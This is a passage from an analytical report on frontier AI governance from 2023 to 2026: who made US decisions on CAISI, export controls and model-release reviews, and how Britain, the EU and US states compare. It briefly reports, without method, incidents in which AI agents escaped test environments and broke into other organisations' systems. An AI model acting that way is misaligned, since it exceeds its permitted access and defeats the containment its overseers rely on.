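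That style of government can also slow things down. Statecraft's interviewer cited reports that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, was personally approving every contract above $100,000, and that more than 200 contracts at the weather and oceans agency were waiting for him. Ball replied that secretaries differ in how much they delegate, and that one who insists on seeing everything encourages their deputies to do the same.

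### Career officials as seen from the White House

Ball's job was to persuade agencies, which in turn needed to persuade him, among others. Career officials sent him memos with a recommendation, a two-hour deadline and very little background. He took this as proof that the "deep state" is real, reasoning that officials who control what the White House knows can do whatever they like.

Ball's description fits Weber's account of expert officials, though the officials' motive is less certain. In his essay, he gives the example of having two hours to clear the remarks of a State Department official who was due to speak in Indonesia the next day. A department might leave so little time because it wanted to slip something past the White House, or because it had finished the speech late. Either way, the staff who wrote the text had most of the control over it, and an official who gets a paragraph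 through this way has every reason not to publicize it.

In *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) surveyed 12 decision-makers from government, universities, business and civil society in North America and Europe. The written questionnaires, designed to take 15 minutes, combined rating scales with open questions about how each person affected their institution and who could affect them. The researchers published the answers as portraits with invented names and real quotations. The respondents include a rabbi, a data science executive and the head of a think tank. Two of the portraits are of people in government.

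"Jaime", a civil servant who works on AI policy, does research for senior officials, attends meetings as an observer and has no part in writing regulations. Jaime declined to answer most questions "for ethical, political, safety, and security reasons".

The other is "Cameron", a senator and former entrepreneur who says he has little influence over the people he works with. He deals with so many subjects that he depends on interest groups to explain the details, and he asks each group who disagrees with it and why. If he later learns of a major objection that a group left out, he discounts that group's view. An adviser who wants a legislator like Cameron to keep listening should present the other side's best argument before someone else does.

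Mackenzie and colleagues report that most of their respondents felt able to change their organisations, especially when a sudden shock made change necessary. This is largely to be expected, because they had selected people who held considerable power. Neither Jaime nor Cameron fits the finding very well. A questionnaire also cannot measure whether people who feel powerful have changed any decisions. Mackenzie and colleagues suggest that informal methods are becoming more common as formal ones fail to keep up with AI, but only as a hypothesis for others to test.

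### How far to trust these accounts

People who describe their own influence tend to overrate it, often sincerely. A drafter remembers the sentences that survived and may never learn that a superior had already decided to do what they proposed. Ball's account is most believable where it doesn't flatter him, such as when he describes the failed first meeting, how little he knew about the intelligence agencies, and how he wrongly expected critics to attack the plan harshly.

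Former officials' accounts also depend on when they give them. Soon after leaving in 2025, Ball described the White House as congenial and told readers that his essay would contain no gossip. By June 2026 he was willing to say that political limits had kept AI governance out of the plan. Former officials who hope to return to government, or whose friends still work there, have good reason to wait before being that frank. Some never speak so openly, and serving officials like Jaime can say almost nothing.

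These accounts include almost no one whose work came to nothing. The National Security Council business that passed to Ball in May 2025 included an executive order that someone had once thought was a good idea but left in draft. Whoever started it may have taken charge of the document, visited the agencies and made themselves useful, as Kalil recommends. Interviewers look for the people behind prominent plans, such as the one the president launched on a stage with five cabinet secretaries, so readers learn which methods successful people used but not how often the same methods failed.

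## Who made the US decisions on frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

The table covers nine decisions that the US government made about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. Decisions are a fairer starting point than interviews, which favour people whose plans succeeded. Each decision has a date and usually a signature, whoever later claims the credit. The table leaves out who first proposed each one, because most of what is known about that comes from unnamed officials.

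| Decision | Who signed or announced it | Legal basis | Who could have stopped it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order on AI, October 2023 | President Biden | The Defense Production Act for duties on companies; the president's control of agencies for the rest | Congress, courts | 448 days |
| AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo | Commerce's general powers over standards | The president, Congress | Still running, under its third name |
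| Revocation of the 2023 order, January 2025 | President Trump | The president's control of agencies | Congress, by passing a law | Still in force |
| Renaming of the institute as CAISI, June 2025 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Commerce's general powers | The president | About 16 months |
| Pause on CAISI's public reports, June 2026 | No signed instruction is public | An instruction inside the executive branch | Lutnick, the president | Unclear |
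| Order on early access to new models, June 2026 | President Trump | The president's control of agencies | Congress, by passing a law | Still in force |
| Export letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Lutnick | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The president, courts on narrow grounds | 18 days |
| Request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6, June 2026 | No signed request is public | None | OpenAI, by refusing | 12 days |
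| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | President Trump | The president's control of agencies | Congress, by passing a law | Due to report by about 1 February 2027 |

No career official signed any of the nine decisions. Having legal force did not make a decision last. The institute has never had the power to compel a company to act, yet it has lasted longer than the order that prompted it. The letter that took two Anthropic models off the market was in effect for less than three weeks.

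### A testing unit that outlived its order

Biden signed the first order on 30 October 2023. It required safety reports from companies and directed Commerce to write guidelines for testing AI models. Two days later, Commerce announced the AI Safety Institute, which it placed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Commerce set up the institute under powers it already had, rather than under the order or an act of Congress, and this turned out to protect it. When Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, the companies' duty to report lost its legal basis, but the institute stayed open. BIS had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the companies' reports regular but had not finished it. The officials who drafted that rule lost months of work for reasons unrelated to its quality.

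A second order followed three days after the revocation. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal trade documents, it required agencies to suspend, revise or rescind earlier actions, and to grant every exemption they lawfully could in the meantime. It also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memos on agencies' use and purchase of AI. Those memos bound only agencies, so the president could have them rewritten without approval from anyone outside the executive branch.

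The institute's agreements with companies survived all this, and it kept testing their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test their models before and after release. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety", and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and CAISI renegotiated the two older ones to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by its own count, the Miami Herald reported.

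In the Aghion–Tirole model, staff do well in quiet periods, and the time from the renaming to the spring of 2026 looks like one for the testers. The president's team had scrapped the policy the testers worked under, renamed their organization and moved on to other things. CAISI chose and ran tests and published results, including two critical evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

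### Four heads, one of them for four days

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, about two weeks after the inauguration. Biden's Commerce Secretary had appointed her, so the election is enough to explain her departure, but not the next two.

In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, who lasted four days. Commerce said it had picked someone else during onboarding. The Washington Post reported that the White House had objected to Burns's ties to Anthropic. Both accounts can be true, because Commerce gave no reason for the change. If the report is right, the White House overruled a department's choice for a position with no binding power, which suggests that the position had started to matter to the White House.

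Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July, after three months. *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026), from the French news site 24matins, noted that nobody had given a reason. A Commerce official then told Axios for *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* that the appointment had always been temporary, and that Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman, an engineering dean from Purdue University, had taken office only on 30 June, and NIST (2026) announced his confirmation on 6 July. If the official described the search accurately, it must have begun almost as soon as Raman arrived, which makes it easier to believe that the appointment was always temporary.

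Raman became acting director of CAISI while continuing to run the rest of NIST. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it does not appear to have done so by early December, so Raman is probably still formally in charge.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre about six months earlier, which would be around the time of Burns's removal. But a White House official said that trouble coordinating with Commerce had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to the president's advisers.

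Different people look good in each of these versions, but in all of them two White House officials with no legal authority over CAISI have been among the people who actually ran it. Their power came from the president's backing and from Lutnick's consent, which he could in theory have withdrawn at any time.

### The instruction to stop publishing

A week after the June order on new models, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. The stated worry was that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account.

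The Journal's report rests on unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied it, telling the Journal that "numerous agencies" were contributing to the president's AI agenda. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to ask that CAISI be able to publish as much of its research as possible. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites the Journal article, so it doesn't independently confirm the pause. But it shows whom Budd thought he had to persuade. He addressed it to Cairncross and Kratsios and sent a copy to Lutnick, whose department contains CAISI.

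Publication had been the testers' main means of influence. An agency that cannot order a company to fix a model can still embarrass the company or warn its customers, and in Carpenter's theory an agency wins allies outside government through a good public record. Officials took away this means of influence with an instruction, which required no statute or rule, and as far as anyone outside can tell, CAISI obeyed it.

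The pause may have been justified, because a detailed public account of how well a model breaks into computers could help attackers. Budd himself accepted that the National Security Agency (NSA) should handle some of the work. The security argument is weaker for the CAISI evaluations Budd singled out for praise, which covered Chinese models that anyone could already download.

### The order that the president refused, then signed

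The June order began with Mythos, an Anthropic model whose ability to find software flaws alarmed officials in April 2026. Aides prepared an order for the president to sign on 21 May. He refused hours before the signing, reportedly because David Sacks, by then his former AI adviser, had raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing from a Washington lobbying firm. The president signed a revised text in private twelve days later.

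BGR found two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while the order allows 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14. The draft also told agencies to consult the director of NIST, whereas the order has them consult Commerce Secretary Lutnick, acting through that director.

Sean Cooksey, a BGR manager and former lawyer to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had perhaps won a battle over timing but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". That seems fair, since the people who wrote the order kept almost all of it. Still, Sacks held no office and could apparently stop a president on the day of a signing, which few people in government can do. His effort was also hardly wasted, because the difference between 90 and 30 days matters to a company in a race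 to release.

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the government may have access to a model for up to 30 days before its developer gives it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that protect important infrastructure. The public might wait longer. News reports, including one by Fortune (2026), instead described the review as coming before a model's public release.

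The three agencies that design the tests, including the Treasury, must consult Cairncross, Kratsios and Commerce but don't need their approval. The director of the NSA alone decides which models are advanced enough to count, after hearing from several other officials. The order sets no penalty for a company that ignores this decision.

The Journal's sources described the order as a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and for Cairncross. Some officials also complained that it gave a new group work that CAISI already did. The order's text largely supports that complaint, since CAISI had been testing models for their hacking skills and the order mentions it only indirectly, through its parent institute. One section of the order took the lead on this testing away from staff who had spent two years building the capacity for it, though the agencies could still use their results.

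The agencies finished the framework around the 60-day deadline. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three unnamed sources, that only participating companies would see the details. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to obtain them. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release the details.

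### Lutnick's letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. On Friday 12 June, Lutnick sent his letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Mayer Brown notes that the licence requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

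The government did not publish the letter. Reuters saw a copy on the Monday and reported that Lutnick had justified it by citing the danger that foreign military intelligence would use the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Bloomberg published the text a day later.

The public evidence does not show who wanted the letter sent. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, written the following week, reports that Amazon had taken concerns about Anthropic's safety to Bessent. Bessent did not oversee AI testing, but companies trusted him. It is unclear whether Amazon's complaint led to the letter.

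We know more about who was left out of the decision than about who made it. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee there had been no interagency review. The committee that rules on disputed licences, which a career official may chair, therefore had no part in the decision.

It also improved Lutnick's standing. Axios's sources said he had been out of favour for straying from the agreed message on television and for not fully grasping what his department covered. Within a week of the letter, he was beside the president at the G7 summit in France and leading talks there on access to advanced models. "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem," a senior official told Axios. Lutnick regained trust after using the power of an office he already held, whereas the usual advice is to win trust first and then get an office with authority.

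Members of Congress could only ask questions. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, sent some of the first on 18 June. His office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) called the Commerce Department's letter a "significant new application" of export law, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called that use of the law unprecedented. Neither Liccardo's questions nor the legal doubts obliged Lutnick to do anything.

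By 27 June, Lutnick had lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff but kept it on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, and the models became available again the next day. In his X post announcing the decision, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he credited BIS's evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands.

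That evaluation is the best sign that staff affected the outcome. Someone at BIS had to assess the risk, and Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick negotiated abroad. Their findings may have persuaded Lutnick to end the controls. He may equally have decided to end them for other reasons, such as the lawsuit or the talks with allies, and then used the evaluation to explain his decision. Internal memos would show whether he decided before the evaluation.

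Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had done "no preparatory work" and had not hired the experts it needed, according to PYMNTS. The first claim is overstated, because CAISI had already run more than 40 evaluations. Khan's criticism would be stronger if it were about whether decision-makers listened to the experts the government had. The government employed people to test models, and it issued its decision to restrict two models three days after their release.

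### A request to OpenAI, and the argument about licences

On 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Adam Conner sets out this sequence in the Center for American Progress article on licensing.

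No law obliged OpenAI to wait, and no official had to sign the request, but it still delayed the launch by 12 days. Anthropic lost 18 days because of Lutnick's letter, which carried a legal risk that the informal request avoided.

Conner, who works on technology policy at this liberal think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The government now sets the standards, influences who gets a model early and signals when a company may release it to everybody. Companies saw what happened to Anthropic and will cooperate to avoid the same treatment. In October, Conner repeated the argument in Lawfare, a site on national security law, and also asked whether the secret framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which would affect Britain's testers.

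Conner also calls Lutnick's letter a "stark contradiction" of the June order, which disclaims any mandatory licensing. The letter went against what most readers would have taken the order to promise, but it did not breach the order's terms. The disclaimer states only that nothing "in this section" authorises a licensing requirement, and a later section preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Lutnick acted under one of those powers.

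The main argument against calling this a licensing system is that a company can refuse. In late September the president invited AI companies to sign a one-page safety accord. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon came to the meeting and declined to sign. This is a weak test, because the accord contains no penalties or timetable and neither company had a new frontier model waiting for approval. "Licensing" would be the wrong word if a leading developer released a model after the government had asked it to wait and Commerce did nothing, but no developer seems to have tried this.

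Conner concedes that the restrictions on Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed similar ones. Conner proposes that Congress give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with disclosure and access to the courts. That would replace the present mixture of law and pressure with formal authority, whose use an official would have to sign for and defend.

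### The AI czar

Newspapers call the president's chief adviser on AI the "AI czar", though the title has no legal meaning. Sacks held the role from January 2025 until March 2026, when he moved to the president's outside council of science advisers. Axios calls Sacks and Sriram Krishnan key architects of the administration's AI agenda. Krishnan was due to leave in June. Neither man could issue a rule, so they relied on persuading people, which Sacks could evidently still do after he left the job, at least until 21 May.

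Nobody replaced Sacks for about six months, and accounts differ on who took the lead. In June Axios listed Lutnick, Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, but said Wiles was not usually involved in AI policy from day to day. The Information credited Wiles with coordinating AI policy for eight months, including that June. Both outlets relied on insiders, and both may have been right about some weeks. Such a large disagreement is a reason for outsiders to be careful about planning a career around reports of who has influence.

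The same Axios article describes a quarrel over jurisdiction. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent's allies thought Cairncross had been too slow to act. Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, was preparing to leave. His departure would further reduce the White House's technical expertise just as it was taking on more of the decisions.

On 4 October the president announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton leads it while remaining director of national intelligence, which in effect makes him a new czar. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Bessent as members.

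As czar, Clayton has no power to give orders. Stan reports that the force has no budget or statutory authority, answers to the president and the chief of staff, and exists to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, religious organisations and others. Clayton has more power in his other job, in which he oversees a group of agencies that includes the NSA. He can set priorities at the NSA, although the Pentagon runs it, but the June order leaves the NSA's director to decide which models the order covers.

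Ferguson has the most direct power over companies. He had already opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, after AI agents escaped from their test environments. A company that ignores the task force may get a demand for documents from Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, under an unrelated law.

The force's deadline is around the start of February 2027, and it does not appear to have published any recommendation by early December. Wiles, one of the two people it answered to, has since left her post.

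By contrast, an order of 29 September telling agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" took effect almost at once. By the next day NIST had put the new term at the top of its main page on the subject, and within two weeks CAISI had its third name. The order met all of Neustadt's conditions for a command that works without persuasion. It was clear and public, it plainly came from the president, nobody doubted his right to give it, and everyone who received it was able to carry it out, since changing a term on a web page is easier than getting a dozen agencies to agree on how to test a model.

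### Did staff lose control once leaders cared?

CAISI's history fits the Aghion–Tirole prediction well. For about a year it tested and published with little interference. Then the cabinet took notice of Mythos. Within three months, the White House had reportedly forced out CAISI's new head and stopped its public reports, the president had given other agencies the lead on testing, and Lutnick had personally signed the letter restricting two models.

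The planned move of three CAISI officials to the White House fits a narrower version of the prediction, in which control passes to the few people who brief the leader. Those three would probably gain influence, while most of their colleagues would have lost some, including the right to publish their work.

Attention is one of several possible causes. The subject changed along with the audience, and evaluations of hacking skills are more sensitive than most of what CAISI published in 2025. Any government might have classified them. Distrust of Anthropic may explain Burns's removal better than interest in CAISI does. Much of the struggle was also between leaders, with Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick taking work from one another, and the model does little to explain which superior wins.

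The June order is evidence against the model. The president paid close enough attention to refuse to sign it, yet he signed a nearly identical text less than two weeks later. If staff wrote most of that text, they kept their real authority when, under the model, they should have lost it. Kingdon's account of policy windows, which favour whoever has a draft ready, explains this better. However, Sacks objected to a late version. Bessent and Cairncross may have rewritten earlier drafts line by line, and the drafters' names are not public.

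These cases also cannot show what a different president would do. Seven of the nine decisions come from the second Trump administration, and Dean Ball's comparison of the two White Houses suggests that staff had more say under Biden. Several of the most revealing details, including why Burns left, who silenced CAISI and what changed the president's mind on 21 May, rely on accounts from unnamed people who had rivals to blame or friends to protect.

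Commerce's choice of a permanent director would be useful evidence. If the new director stays for a year or more and CAISI starts publishing again while the president still cares about AI, the prediction will look too pessimistic about staff. If the post stays empty and the three officials become established at the White House, someone who wants to influence the testing of frontier models would do better to look for work near them than at CAISI.

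## Britain, the European Union and the US states compared

The people who test frontier models for the governments in Washington, London and Brussels have similar enough skills that many could do one another's jobs, but their power to make a company do something depends on which government employs them. Comparing governments is therefore one way to distinguish the power that comes with an office from what people gain through their careers.

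### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain founded its testing institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of a government department, and its staff are civil servants. In May 2024 it had just over 30 researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report*. The institute now says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

Few of the institute's leaders rose through the civil service. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor who published a widely read essay on the dangers of "God-like AI" in April 2023. Two months later he was running the government's new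 AI taskforce, the institute's predecessor. The main exception is the interim director, Adam Beaumont, who was a top AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

Leung became chief technology officer within about six months of the institute's launch. A graduate who joined the civil service's main training scheme on launch day would still have been in a first or second placement by then. Collin Burns, who also came from AI companies, lasted four days as head of CAISI in Washington. The cases differ in many ways, but a background at an AI company clearly helped more in London in 2024 than in Washington in 2026.

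British law requires the civil service to hire on merit after fair and open competition, and the Civil Service Commission enforces that rule. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes a pilot it ran with the institute, which used exceptions to the rule to recruit AI specialists. The Commission has since extended the approach to other organisations. As a safeguard, it publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts.

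The UK's AI Security Institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000), close to the ceiling for General Schedule pay in the United States. The Star reports that many of the staff turned down packages worth millions. The institute's job advertisement *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* asks for a security clearance that requires at least two years' residence in the UK, which excludes some people regardless of salary. An expert interviewed for GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* says that rigid promotion structures frustrate technical staff and that standard interview panels can miss people with rare skills.

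The institute has ample staff and money, but it has no regulatory power and cannot compel a company to do anything. Its researchers do not learn how companies trained the models they test. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs from three parties, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will give access to models before release, disclose incidents, or act when the institute thinks a model is more dangerous than they do.

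The institute resembles CAISI in this respect. Its much larger budget has bought it more researchers and a better reputation, but no formal authority.

### The bill before Parliament

Soon after Labour won the 2024 election, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told technology executives that a coming AI bill would focus on large language models and make what is now the AI Security Institute an arm's-length body, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. The bill never became law. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. The minister replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*.

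The incidents of 2026 changed the government's position. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 12 October that the government would set up a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents and consider how its cybersecurity bill could better protect essential services (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Its clause on AI followed a week later.

Smith, who opposes the clause, explains how it could reach companies abroad. If an energy company or data centre uses a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. Ministers could then make the developer test its models, and could impose sanctions if it refused. According to Telecompaper, much of the detail will come in later regulations, after the government has consulted industry. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that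 the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, but that the bill was still going through Parliament four days later.

These powers would belong to ministers, but British officials can use most ministerial powers in the minister's name without a written delegation. The Court of Appeal accepted this in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a case about a requisitioned factory, because ministers could not take every decision themselves. An American official would need a delegation to do the same, and perhaps an appointment as an officer. So if the clause becomes law, a fairly junior civil servant in London could decide which tests a developer has to run. That person might well work at the institute, which already has the expertise.

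Making the institute an arm's-length body, as Kyle proposed, would protect its findings from ministers. But its staff could no longer use ministers' powers, because the *Carltona* principle generally covers only a department's own staff. They would have formal powers only if Parliament gave them some.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that the testers should not become regulators, since this would threaten their standing as a trusted, independent technical body. Companies may share less with an organisation that can punish them. The Commons committee is more concerned about testers having too little power, and lists the lack of a legal right of access to models among ten gaps in Britain's rules. Its case looks stronger after this summer's incidents, because companies are least likely to cooperate when they have something embarrassing to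 hide. Both sides could get most of what they want if the testers kept to testing and a separate office issued the orders.

Smith mainly worries that regulation will delay British access to new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Britain had no law on frontier AI, so such a law cannot explain the British delays. Differences in data protection law or in companies' commercial plans may explain many of them.

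### Advisers and ministers in London

The British prime minister's political advisers have less formal power than their influence suggests. Under a 2010 law, special advisers may not authorise public spending, manage permanent civil servants or use legal powers. Tony Blair had earlier made an order, in 1997, that let up to three advisers in Downing Street give instructions to officials, but his successor revoked it.

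Matt Clifford, a technology investor, had great influence on AI policy without such powers. He helped to organise the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park for one prime minister and wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, for the next. Ministers accepted all 50 recommendations, at least in part, on the day the plan came out. This is weaker evidence of his influence than it looks, because the government had asked for a plan to speed up the use of AI and had chosen someone who wanted the same thing. Clifford then advised the prime minister on carrying out the plan, but left within months.

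Leung is now the prime minister's AI adviser as well as the institute's chief technology officer. The AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Misuse Red Team* offers researchers "direct lines to No. 10". A worrying test result can therefore reach the prime minister without passing through several layers of officials. CAISI's staff gained similar access to the White House only when the administration planned to move three of their senior colleagues there. Leung could easily lose this access, though, because a new prime minister could choose another adviser on their first day.

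Narayan went from his first election to formal authority much faster than most officials could. He entered Parliament in July 2024, became a junior minister 14 months later and was attending cabinet by October 2026. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he says the prime minister gave him a seat at the cabinet table because the government's first responsibility is to keep the country safe. British ministers nearly always sit in Parliament, so the governing party chooses from a few hundred MPs, among whom someone with a technology background stands out. The hard part is getting a safe enough seat, and a minister can lose the job in any reshuffle.

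### The EU's AI Office

Narayan recalled in the speech that Britain's early laws against child labour in factories achieved little because nobody could enforce them. In 1833 the government created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The European Union is in a rather similar position with AI. It has strong powers over the companies that make general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks, but few staff to exercise those powers. When the powers were about to take effect, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

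The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. People can join it in several ways, and their contracts affect what they may do there.

- Career officials usually pass an open competition, which puts them on a list from which units can recruit. They have some of the most secure jobs in any government.
- Contract staff can join more quickly, and the office has used this route for technology specialists. They can normally stay at the Commission for no more than six years, and they work under the supervision of officials or temporary staff.
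- Seconded national experts come from governments and other public bodies in member states, which go on paying their salaries. They usually return after a few years and may not hold management posts.

At the EU office, a machine-learning researcher on a contract may know more about a model than the permanent official who supervises them and signs the letter. The office generally hires only EU citizens, which rules out most people who work at its British and American counterparts.

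The first director of the European AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, is an economist who joined the Commission in 1997 and took charge of the office 27 years later. People who advise starting early have this kind of career in mind, and hers was very slow. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the office, rose through electoral politics. She entered the Finnish parliament in 2007, served as a minister and a member of the European Parliament, and joined the Commission in December 2024.

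### The powers that took effect in August 2026

The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, came into force in August 2024. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the powers the Commission gained on that date. The Commission can demand documents and information (article 91), evaluate a model and get access to it (article 92), order a provider to correct a problem (article 93) and impose fines (article 101).

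Under article 93, the Commission can make a company restrict its model or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Neither CAISI nor the British institute has any of these powers.

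The EU's AI Act gives the powers to request documents and impose fines to the Commission as a whole, while the AI Office investigates and drafts decisions. The 27 commissioners decide by majority, though they can let one commissioner or a senior official take routine decisions for them. A director may be able to approve a request for documents, but a large fine would almost certainly go to the commissioners. Companies can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

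The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August, when the AI Office sent providers a "simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The label may mislead, because a company may leave a "simple request" unanswered under EU competition law, whereas the AI Act provides for fines if a provider does not comply with a request or gives misleading answers. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

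In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. According to the summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The British committee fears this situation, and the EU could respond to it with a formal demand.

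Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely reason is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment. If the exemption applies, the office's new powers do not cover some of the riskiest work AI companies do. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider or ordered a model off the market.

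The EU has also amended the Act through a law called the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). From 2 December 2026, the law also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The powers over general-purpose models took effect on time. National regulators, who share the work of enforcing the rest of the Act, are further behind. By March, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission whom to contact about market surveillance.

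Someone who joined a national regulator in 2025 to work on high-risk systems may therefore wait years to use the job's powers. An official working on general-purpose models at the AI Office could start using theirs in August 2026, though the two careers may look identical on paper.

### Who enforces the state laws

In the American states, elected officials hold much of the formal authority over AI companies. California's SB 53 leaves enforcement to the state attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Companies report safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, so the law gave new duties to the office's existing staff.

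New York's attorney general can also sue developers under the RAISE Act. The act creates an office to oversee these developers, housed in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office's first staff will help decide what counts as an adequate safety report. Someone who wants a new post backed by legal powers may do better to join this office than a larger, better-known federal unit that can only advise.

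From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Many of the jobs it creates will probably be at private auditing firms. Auditors cannot fine anyone, but a critical audit could give the state a reason to act.

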